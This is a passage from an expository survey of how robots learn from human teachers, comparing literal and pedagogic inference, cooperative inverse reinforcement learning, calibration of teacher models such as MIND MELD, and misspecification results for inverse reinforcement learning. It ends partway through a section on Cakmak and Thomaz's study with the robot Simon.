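*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) considers how a robot's appearance might affect teachers' tendency to give too much praise. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy, which it describes as a neglected question. Ho's experiments with scripted dogs suggest that people can badly misjudge the effect of their feedback. In the first experiment, 37 people rated the dogs 3.45 out of 5 for responsiveness, even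 though the dogs ignored everything their teachers did.

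## Learners that assume people are trying to teach

SABL and COACH treat praise as a message, but they assume that the teacher only reports her judgement of each action. A teacher can also choose her own actions based on what she expects the learner to conclude from them. Someone who shows a new flatmate how to lock the front door may rattle the handle afterwards, which she would never do alone. A learner that expects this behaviour can infer more from what she does and what she leaves out. But if she was only locking the door, the learner will mistake ordinary actions for hints.

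### Literal and pedagogic inference

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, explain the difference with a person who walks past a lawn while a robot watches. The robot knows that people may always use the pavement, and it has to work out whether they may also walk on the grass. The example has two kinds of person and two kinds of robot, each defined in terms of the one before:

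1. The literal teacher takes any route that suits her. If the grass is allowed, she is equally likely to choose the grass or the pavement. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement.
2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal teacher and applies Bayes' rule.
3. The pedagogic teacher takes the route that best informs the literal robot. If the grass is allowed, she always walks on it.
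4. The pedagogic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic teacher. Some papers call it "pragmatic", a linguist's term for working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

Suppose each robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. The literal robot's teacher model gives this choice a probability of 1/2 if the grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

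The pedagogic robot's model assumes that a teacher who is allowed to use the grass never takes the pavement, so the first probability is 0 and the answer is also 0.

Each robot draws the right conclusion from the teacher it expects. When a pedagogic teacher takes the pavement, the grass is forbidden, and the literal robot's estimate of 1/3 is too cautious. When a literal teacher takes the pavement beside a lawn where walking is allowed, the pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If she crosses the grass the next day, the literal robot concludes that it is allowed, but the pedagogic robot has already ruled that out. It also gives zero probability to a teacher crossing a forbidden lawn, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Practical versions avoid this by using the Boltzmann rule, which gives every action some probability, but they can still become far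 too confident.

### The game behind the recursion

People have a reason to teach a robot that will later work for them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward at every step, but it depends on a parameter, θ, that only the person knows. Each player sees what the other does. Although the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, the person gains by revealing θ because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

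In their worked example, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a literal teacher makes two staples. The robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. This total is 4.08 higher, even though the two items she makes herself are worth 0.02 less.

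The same calculation gives the full range of θ in which teaching helps. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A literal teacher would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert's ordinary behaviour is not always the best lesson, even when the robot expects that behaviour.

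They also simulated a person steering a robot round a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The simulated expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher who planned an instructive route visited other valuable areas too, and the robot learned a more accurate reward function on all three measures. The robot did best when it assumed a moderately noisy teacher. If it assumed a perfect one, many reward functions would lead to the same best route, so the teacher could not show which one she meant.

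In that simulation, only the teacher changed her behaviour, and the robot still interpreted it literally. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, calculated what happens when the robot also expects to be taught. In a simulated kitchen, a person wants one of four meals and can't tell the robot which. With fairly consistent people (β = 5), the pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With very erratic people (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. In a simpler kitchen with two recipes, the robot starts out believing that the person wants salad when she wants soup. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup, while a literal robot carries on with the salad.

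The simulated people in these games follow the model perfectly, and the two players share a convention from the start. Fisac and colleagues point out that conventions can differ. A person with a red button and a blue button could use either one to ask for the red object, as long as the robot uses the same convention. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve such games, which made it possible to solve larger ones. In those larger games, the best strategy for the person still included teaching.

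### How people demonstrate

People change their behaviour when they want to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports two experiments with workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The others earned one if a partner, who would see their route, could work out where the goal was. For two of the goals, one final approach revealed the goal earlier than the other. People showing the goal to a partner took the more informative approach on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

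The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those only doing the task took short routes to the goal, while those showing it wandered across several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. On average, those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those only doing it. The detours didn't lower their scores.

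Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes a literal teacher. The algorithm recovered the reward function more accurately from the showing routes, so people's efforts to teach can help even a learner that doesn't account for them.

### Which mistake costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach or just act has to choose an assumption. Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking of the possible pairs. Write U(H, R) for the payoff when person H works with robot R, with the subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

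U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best possible response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best possible response to H₀.

The proof needs three assumptions. The person and the robot must share a payoff, which can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The robot must respond optimally to its model of the person. The person's attempt to teach the literal robot must not leave the pair worse off than if she had acted literally, though she may otherwise be irrational in any way. Under these conditions, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

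That comparison changes the person as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. The lawn shows why this matters. Suppose that three lawns in four are open, that both robots know this, and that the payoff is how often the robot guesses correctly. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 60%, so it guesses "allowed" every time. The pedagogic robot guesses "forbidden" whenever it sees someone on the pavement. Their accuracy is then:

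| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pedagogic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The numbers fit the ranking, and the literal robot has the better worst case, as the proof guarantees in general. But the pedagogic robot does better on average when more than a third of people are pedagogic. The theorem therefore supports the literal robot if the designer wants to limit the damage from a wrong assumption. It doesn't settle which robot does better with a real mixture of people, because that depends on how they behave.

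### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from the 60 people recruited for Ho's coloured-tile experiment. They modelled the literal teacher with the Boltzmann rule. The pedagogic teacher followed the same rule but also valued increasing the literal robot's belief in the true reward function, and a weight, κ, set how much she cared about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the settings from a 2018 follow-up by Ho's group, which had chosen them so that the model's demonstrations resembled people's. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions.

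As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing it. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better, as expected, when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated pedagogic teachers, so real teaching must differ from the model in some way.

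Not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the model describes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the "doing" group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the "showing" group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

They also tried a finer mixture, in which each person chooses some actions pedagogically and others literally. The best fit for the group as a whole was an even split. When every simulated person split their actions evenly, the pedagogic robot still got 97% right. When the simulated people varied as much as the real ones seemed to, its accuracy was again 90%. Differences between people therefore lowered its accuracy more than an even split in everyone did.

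Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal robot, so this variation explains only part of the gap. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways. One reason may be that participants were teaching another person, who could be expected to recognise that a loop was deliberate, while the model describes someone teaching a literal robot. Participants also never saw what their partner had learned, so they couldn't adjust their teaching. The data therefore can't show how the same people would have taught a robot that responded to them.

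Milli and Dragan suggest designing robots that are easier to teach, to help people become more pedagogic, instead of making the robots more pedagogic. A simpler robot might then be better, if people can teach it more easily.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the half-and-half mixture. The mixture predicted people's actions far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. They use a small example to explain how this can happen.

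Suppose a person has one of two goals, A or B, and can take one of three actions, x, y or z. A researcher has nine observations. With goal A, people chose x twice and y once. With goal B, they chose y twice and z four times. Two teacher models agree about goal A and differ about goal B:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
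| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The researcher scores a model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the nine actions, given each person's goal. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, about 0.0033. The second scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, about 0.0008, so the first model assigns the data four times the probability that the second does.

A robot has the opposite task of inferring the goal from the action. Under both models, x always means A and z always means B, so only the three observations of y affect the score. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after y and scores (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. The second model gives B a probability of 2/3 after y. Since one of the three people wanted A and two wanted B, it scores (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, so it is better at inferring goals even though it is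 worse at predicting actions.

The second model misstates how often people with goal B choose z, but this doesn't harm its inferences because z reveals the goal anyway. Its exaggerated figure for y even improves them by offsetting an error in the starting odds. The robot began by treating the goals as equally likely, although six of the nine observations came from people with goal B. With the correct starting odds of one to two, the first model would have scored 4/27, or about 0.148, and the second only 16/125, or 0.128.

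With the right odds, a perfectly accurate teacher model would also be the best one for inference on average. Real teacher models are never perfect, so the one that best predicts people's actions may not be the best for inferring their goals, even when the odds are right. For example, a model may misjudge which of two equally revealing actions people prefer, which makes its predictions worse but doesn't harm inference. Designers could fit a model directly to the inference score, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because every step involves all the possible goals.

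### Where expecting a teacher helped

Other studies with real people favour the pedagogic learner. In *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), 40 Mechanical Turk workers (39 after exclusions) taught a friend four rules about text, such as "ends in s" and "exactly five digits". They wrote strings and labelled each one as following or breaking the rule. They tended to write near misses, such as "sneezes" as an example of "ends in s" and "breeze" as a counterexample. The strings in each lesson formed an average of 3.27 clusters of similar strings, compared with about five expected by chance.

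The ordinary learner assumed that someone had drawn the strings at random and labelled them. The pedagogic learner worked out, for each candidate rule, how likely a helpful teacher would be to write that lesson. In Ouyang and Frank's tests, the pedagogic learner was never clearly worse than the ordinary one and was sometimes much better, with an accuracy of 0.8 against 0.25 in one case. Each learner had only three candidate rules to choose from, which made the task easier. The researchers also built the pedagogic learner's list of possible lessons from ones that people had written, so its model of a teacher matched its real teachers unusually closely.

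In a live test for *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), 30 people gave strings of zeros and ones to a program that had to find the rule they had in mind. The ordinary version picked at random among the rules that fitted. The pedagogic version picked the rule most likely to have led a helpful person to give those strings. When people could give only examples that followed the rule, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pedagogic version and 51% with the ordinary one. With the ordinary version they had to fall back on counterexamples, which they found hard to think of. Overall, they needed about 2.5 fewer examples with the pedagogic version, and 86.6% preferred it. To keep the program fast enough, the researchers limited it to 350 rules and strings of up to ten digits.

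These programs learned rules about text rather than rewards, but the inference has the same form. The teacher's situation is probably the more important difference from the tile experiment. People write "sneezes" and "breeze" side by side only to make a point, so a learner can safely assume that they are teaching. But a demonstration also gets the task done, and participants in the tile experiment earned points for their own routes, so the same route could be a lesson, a short cut or both.

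In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019), Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by having the learner infer which kind of teacher it had. Their system searched for a target word by asking a person whether other words were relevant to it. A naive teacher judges only the relevance of the word she is asked about. A planning teacher also considers which question her answer will lead to, and may say "yes" to a weak match because it moves the search in the right direction. Such answers carry more information. If only two words are possible and one fits better, a planning teacher says "yes" to the better word and "no" to the other, so a learner that understands her strategy needs to ask only once. A learner that expects naive answers treats each one as partly random and has to ask about both words several times.

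The learner's teacher model combined the two:

P(answer) = (1 − α) × P(answer from a naive teacher) + α × P(answer from a planning teacher)

Here α is the weight on planning. The learner starts without favoring any value of α and estimates both α and the target from the person's answers.

Peltola and colleagues first ran 100 simulated searches for each combination of teacher and learner. A planning teacher improved the results even when the learner took her answers at face value, and more so when the learner expected planning. Performance dropped sharply when a naive teacher was paired with a learner that expected planning. The mixture did about as well as the correct model with either kind of teacher. These results fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the mixture's performance suggests that designers may not have to choose between the two assumptions about the teacher.

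They then asked ten university students and researchers to help the system find each of 20 words as quickly as possible by answering yes or no. The learner with the mixture found more relevant words than the learner that assumed naive answers, and after 12 questions the difference was significant (p < 0.01). The sample was very small, though, and the instruction to be quick may have encouraged people to plan. The study also didn't test a learner that always expected planning, so it supports allowing for the possibility that people are teaching, but not assuming that they always are.

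Peltola's mixture helped its learner, whereas Milli and Dragan's did not help their robot. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Peltola's learner had the advantage of choosing its own questions and getting a dozen or more answers from the same person.

### A reply from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, accept that a pedagogic robot may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about people, but argue that a literal robot has a worse fault, which is that sometimes nothing the person does can correct it in time.

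The lawn shows how this happens. If the grass is forbidden, the pavement is the only good route, and if it is allowed, there are two. Let b be the literal robot's initial probability that the grass is forbidden. After it sees a perfectly rational person take the pavement, that probability rises to

2b / (1 + b)

and no further, however rational the robot believes her to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b is below 1/3, the result stays below 1/2. A robot that starts at 1/4 reaches only 0.4 and still thinks that the grass is probably allowed, although she has done the one thing that could tell it otherwise. A second walk on the pavement would bring it to 57%, so the ceiling matters most when the robot acts before she gets another turn.

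In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and the person gets no second turn to signal which one she wants. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape could continue with a block at the side or on top. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident that she wants the other shape, it builds that one wherever she places her block. A pedagogic robot takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape and a block on top as a request for the second, so she can get either shape whatever the robot believed beforehand. For a class of tasks like this one, the paper proves that a single round of the recursion gives the best possible pair of strategies, which removes much of the computation.

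The argument is theoretical, with a simple block-building example and no trial with real users, so it doesn't overturn the result on Ho's data. But it does show that comparing the robots only on accuracy can miss an important difference in the mistakes they make. In the earlier example, where three lawns in four are open, the literal robot is right more often with literal people, but it wrongly approves every forbidden lawn. The pedagogic robot approves none of the forbidden lawns but avoids half of the open ones. If walking on a forbidden lawn does far more harm than taking a longer route, a designer might reasonably prefer the pedagogic robot even for people who aren't trying to teach. In the block task, the different mistakes are closer to equally harmful. A literal person who wants the second shape may place a block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the pedagogic robot will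 then build the first shape.

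## Fitting a model to each teacher, and the cost of a wrong one

Milli and Dragan's ranking sorts people into literal and pedagogic types, but the people in their data varied more than that, which lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy. One remedy is to fit a separate model to each teacher, with the learner watching her long enough to infer both what she wants and how she tends to go wrong in pursuing it. But behaviour alone can't separate the two, however much of it the learner sees.

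### Two explanations for every action

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, the procedure that turns her wishes into actions, biases included. The learner sees only the behaviour that results, p(R). Suppose she walks round the rug. Two pairs explain this equally well:

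- Going round is worth 1 point to her and crossing is worth 0, and she picks the option with the most points.
- Going round is worth −1 point to her and crossing is worth 0, and she picks the option with the fewest points.

In general, if −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two reversals cancel in every situation, so the pairs cannot be told apart by observation. But a helpful robot should go round the rug in the first case and cross it in the second.

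She might also go round out of habit and want nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof just takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder ambiguity, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Watching an optimal person in more environments can reduce that ambiguity, but it doesn't help here, since both pairs also explain the behaviour in each new environment.

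Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing p and R adds very little to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The pair with a habit and no wishes is probably simpler than a realistic one, which has to describe her wishes and her biases separately. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is right.

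The possible loss is large. Regret is the reward that a robot forgoes by not acting in the best way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any behaviour π the robot chooses,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible for any behaviour and any R

Since every R fits what the robot has seen, it can't rule out the R that makes its choice this bad.

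To get further, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about the person's planner or goals that it can't infer from observation. The learners in earlier sections all have one. The Boltzmann rule assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more. SABL assumes that teachers rarely misjudge an action, and without that assumption it could interpret all praise as criticism.

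Calibration tasks are another way to supply the missing information. The designer gives a person a goal, or a task with a known right answer, and records what she does. Because R is known, her behaviour is evidence about p, which the learner can use when R is unknown. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β this way. The learner must still assume that she pursued the goal she was given and that she will plan the same way later.

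### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a learner can discover p without a list of biases to look for in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a learner that attributes everything to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

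The experiment used only simulated demonstrators, which moved around 14-by-14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. One demonstrator was optimal, one gave in to nearby temptations, one took detours to avoid them, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

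The learner represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns behaviour. It could adjust either the network or the reward function until the output matched a demonstration. The first algorithm relied on calibration:

1. Adjust the network to fit 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards.
2. Freeze the network, then adjust the rewards to fit 1,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

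The second algorithm had no known rewards and assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal:

1. Train the network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal planner.
2. Use this network to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 biased demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards further to fit those demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues scored each result by calculating how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function. The table shows this as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over ten runs. The ranges cover two versions of the second algorithm, one that made the final adjustments in turn and one that made them together.

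| Teacher model | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | The same with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 85.0–86.4% | 86.2–88.5% | 88.4–91.3% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

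Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network only approximates planning, and with an optimal demonstrator the approximation hurt performance more than the learning helped. In that case the exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learned networks reached about 87%. Their pessimism seems a little overdone for noisy demonstrators, because the exact planner could fail almost completely with them. On average, the exact planner did worse than the learned networks.

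A further test illustrates the identifiability problem. When the second algorithm skipped its near-optimal start, it scored 2.6% or −3.9%, depending on the version. Yet the version that scored 2.6% predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on maps with new walls, while no other learner in the comparison predicted more than 63.6%. Its planner and rewards together predicted the behaviour well, but the rewards were useless on their own.

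The experiment doesn't show that the method would work with people. It assumes that a demonstrator has the same biases in every task, and no person would provide 7,000 calibration demonstrations.

### Calibrating a person's corrections

A learner needs far less data from each person if it already knows how people tend to differ. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, used this idea to help people teach a simulated car. Their system learns from corrective labels instead of rewards. While the car drives itself, the teacher turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing, and each angle she chooses is a label. MIND MELD never infers a reward function. It estimates how her labels deviate from the right ones and adjusts them before the car learns from them:

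1. The researchers recorded 16 drives, some of them successful and some not. A path-planning program and a controller calculated the right steering angle, o, at each moment.
2. A group of 76 people gave corrections, a, for the recorded drives. The system calculated each error, d = o − a.
3. A neural network learned to predict d from two inputs: the person's corrections just before and after that moment, and a set of numbers, w, that describes her style. Part of the network also had to work out w from the corrections and the predicted errors, which encouraged w to capture real differences between people.
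4. A new teacher corrects the same drives. The network stays fixed and w starts at the average for the first group, then changes until the network predicts her errors as well as it can.
5. When she teaches a new task, the system replaces each correction with a plus the predicted d.

For example, if a teacher tends to turn the wheel 60 degrees when 90 would be right, the system might increase a later 40-degree correction to 60 degrees.

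A second group of 42 people then taught the car to reach an orange ball without hitting anything. Each person used three algorithms in random order: MIND MELD, DAgger and behavioural cloning. DAgger, a standard method, retrains the car after every attempt, using all the corrections so far and assuming they are right. Behavioural cloning copies the person's own driving. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning. After nine rounds of teaching, the chance that it had reached the ball at least three times was above 80% with MIND MELD and below 50% with the other two. People also rated MIND MELD as less work than DAgger, although their task was the same with both.

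MIND MELD improved the second group's labels by 37.6%, but Schrum and colleagues measured this on the calibration drives, where the system had already fitted w to each person. The driving results are better evidence, but they don't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because none of the three algorithms applied the same average correction to everyone. There is some sign that individual style mattered, since w correlated with people's tendency to respond late or early and to turn too far or not far enough. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger also tended to be greater for people whose corrections came later (r = 0.36).

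The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 22, and the test resembled the calibration drives. An earlier paper on the method, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), points out that the method assumes each calibration task has a single best solution. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good but the system counts only one as best, it would treat someone who prefers the other as making an error.

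The calibration tasks also need answers that a program can calculate. This is easy for steering round obstacles, but people use reward learning for goals that nobody can write down. A designer would have to calibrate on something simple and hope that the person's style carries over to the real task. Every new teacher also has to do the calibration, which takes a lot of effort when there are many teachers. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) extended the approach so that the robot could also teach the person to give better demonstrations.

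### How wrong a teacher model can be

An accurate model of the teacher can help the learner a lot. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't infer her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that models her optimism can infer which reward she values more.

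No calibration will produce a perfect model, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. Hong and colleagues prove that in the worst case it isn't, using a teacher contrived to mislead the learner. Their proof depends on continuous actions. If the data contain a steering angle of exactly 31.4 degrees, they change how likely the teacher is to choose that exact angle and leave the nearby ones almost alone. This barely alters her overall behaviour, but the altered angle is the one in the learner's data.

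Real people are unlikely to have biases of this kind. For teachers who satisfy the smoothness condition, the error in the teacher model limits the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also calculate how large the model error can get when the learner is wrong about how steeply a person discounts later rewards:

average error in the teacher model ≤ 2AR|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

A is the number of available actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ₁ is the model's discount factor and γ₂ is the person's. The error goes to zero as the two discount factors converge. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit on the error is 50. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 it is 500, even though they are ten times closer together, because both planners look much further ahead. The formula therefore shows that a better model will eventually help, but it gives little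 indication of how good a particular model needs to be.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on data from ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights, treated it as the true teacher and used a learner to infer where the pad was. They then made the learner's model of the teacher more human in stages, by mixing more of the imitation into a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign of the worst case. This was a fairly easy test, since the learner had only one number to infer and the ten people were combined into a single average teacher. The models also moved straight towards the true teacher, which a designer can't arrange without knowing what that teacher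 is like. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who trusts the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward function without noticing.

Skalse and Abate, who wrote both of the misspecification papers from the first section, object to measuring the error as a distance between the numbers that define two reward functions, as Hong and colleagues do. Suppose that going round the rug is worth 1 point and crossing is worth 0. Multiplying both values by 1,000 creates a huge distance but changes nobody's ranking of the routes. If the values are 0.001 and 0, swapping them creates a tiny distance and reverses the ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a distance, d, that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all behaviours the same way. Let f be the learner's teacher model and g the way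 the person really behaves. The main requirement for f to be "ε-robust" to g is that

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Whenever her behaviour fits the reward function R₁ under the model but she actually wants R₂, the two reward functions must be within ε of each other.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out exactly which teachers the Boltzmann model can handle, given unlimited data. If the robot only needs to find the best behaviour, the model tolerates any teacher who sometimes takes every action and satisfies

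most probable action in situation s = best action in situation s

Someone who takes the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20% passes this test, although she is wrong more often than right. A short-sighted person who usually walks to a small nearby reward fails it if she should have gone further. If the robot needs to rank all behaviours correctly, perhaps because the best one might become impossible, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β.

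Neither version tolerates a wrong discount factor, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Give every situation s an arbitrary number, Φ(s), and add γ₁Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step. For a planner with discount factor γ₁, the additions cancel along any route, except for a constant that depends on where the route starts. The learner therefore can't tell whether they are part of the reward function. For a planner with discount factor γ₂, they leave something behind:

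(γ₁ − γ₂) × the discounted sum of Φ over the situations it visits

If the factors differ by 0.01 and Φ is 1,000 at one location, each visit there is worth 10 points the teacher never intended, before discounting. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a small gap between the factors can cause a large error.

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right result, and left the question for later. Their 2024 analysis found that it doesn't always. In special cases, prior knowledge about what a person might want can make up for a poor model of how she plans. For instance, if the designer knows that only one particular step earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best.

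### Teachers who change their approach

MIND MELD fits w once and doesn't update it, though Schrum and colleagues expect people's styles to drift over longer periods. The answers that Hilpert and colleagues collected from people watching robots learn suggest that more than style may change.

Hilpert and colleagues sort the answers into the TOSS framework (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). A trigger is what prompts the teacher to step in, an objective is what she hopes to change, a signal is what she sends, and a strategy is her overall plan. People didn't keep to one strategy. Some coached the robot with feedback and advice. Others wanted to act as engineers and add a sensor or a better gripper, or act as designers and make the task easier by removing a few vases. The researchers suggest that teachers give feedback until the robot seems to have reached its limit, then switch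 to changing the robot or the task. Objectives may also shift from mastering one part of the task to completing all of it.

A learner with a fixed teacher model could misread several of these changes. Some people judged the robot against its own earlier attempts and others against the demands of the task, so praise might mean "better than before" or "correct". Some held back to see what the robot could do alone, and I-SABL might treat that silence as feedback on the robot's latest action. A teacher who thinks the robot needs a new sensor may have no way to say so using praise and criticism buttons.

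The evidence for a regular sequence is thin. The study is exploratory, one researcher did most of the coding, and the participants never had to live with the results of their teaching. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) did measure a change over repeated rounds. After the first round of positive feedback, 54% of participants taught more when the feedback took account of what they had intended, compared with 47% when it covered only performance. By the fifth round, the figures had fallen to 29% and 27%. A model that predicted how much someone teaches from the first round alone would soon be out of date.

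Hilpert and colleagues propose that robots should recognise when a teacher changes strategy and adapt to it. Their categories could also make simulated teachers more realistic. But a more flexible teacher model makes the identifiability problem harder. If a teacher stops praising the robot, she may dislike what it is doing, or she may have decided to let it practise alone. A calibration session at the start can't distinguish these cases, so the robot would have to ask her or calibrate again.

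## Teaching people how to teach a particular algorithm

MIND MELD lets people teach as they like and corrects their errors afterwards. A designer can instead leave the algorithm alone and show people which examples, demonstrations or rewards it learns best from. These depend on the algorithm, and people who don't know how it works seldom give them.

### What people do without instruction

In 2010, Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot called Simon what a "house" is. Each example was a pair of paper shapes, one above the other, and a house was any pair with a pink triangle above a square. Only three of a pair's six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece) determined whether it was a house. The teacher laid out a pair and either told Simon whether it was a house or asked Simon to say. Simon's algorithm kept a list of all the rules that fitted the examples so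 far.

The shortest complete lesson has five examples:

1. Show any house. Each of its six features may or may not matter, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain.
2. Show a second house that differs in all three irrelevant features. This removes every rule that includes any of them and leaves 2³ = 8.
3. Show three pairs that are not houses, each differing from a house in just one of the features that matter. Each of these halves the list, to 4, then 2, then 1.

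Only six of the 24 people narrowed the list of possible rules to one, and they needed an average of 10.7 examples. Most people sensibly started with a house, but only two ever changed all three irrelevant features at once. About a third of the pairs that weren't houses halved the list. The rest differed from a house in too many ways or repeated something the robot had already learned.

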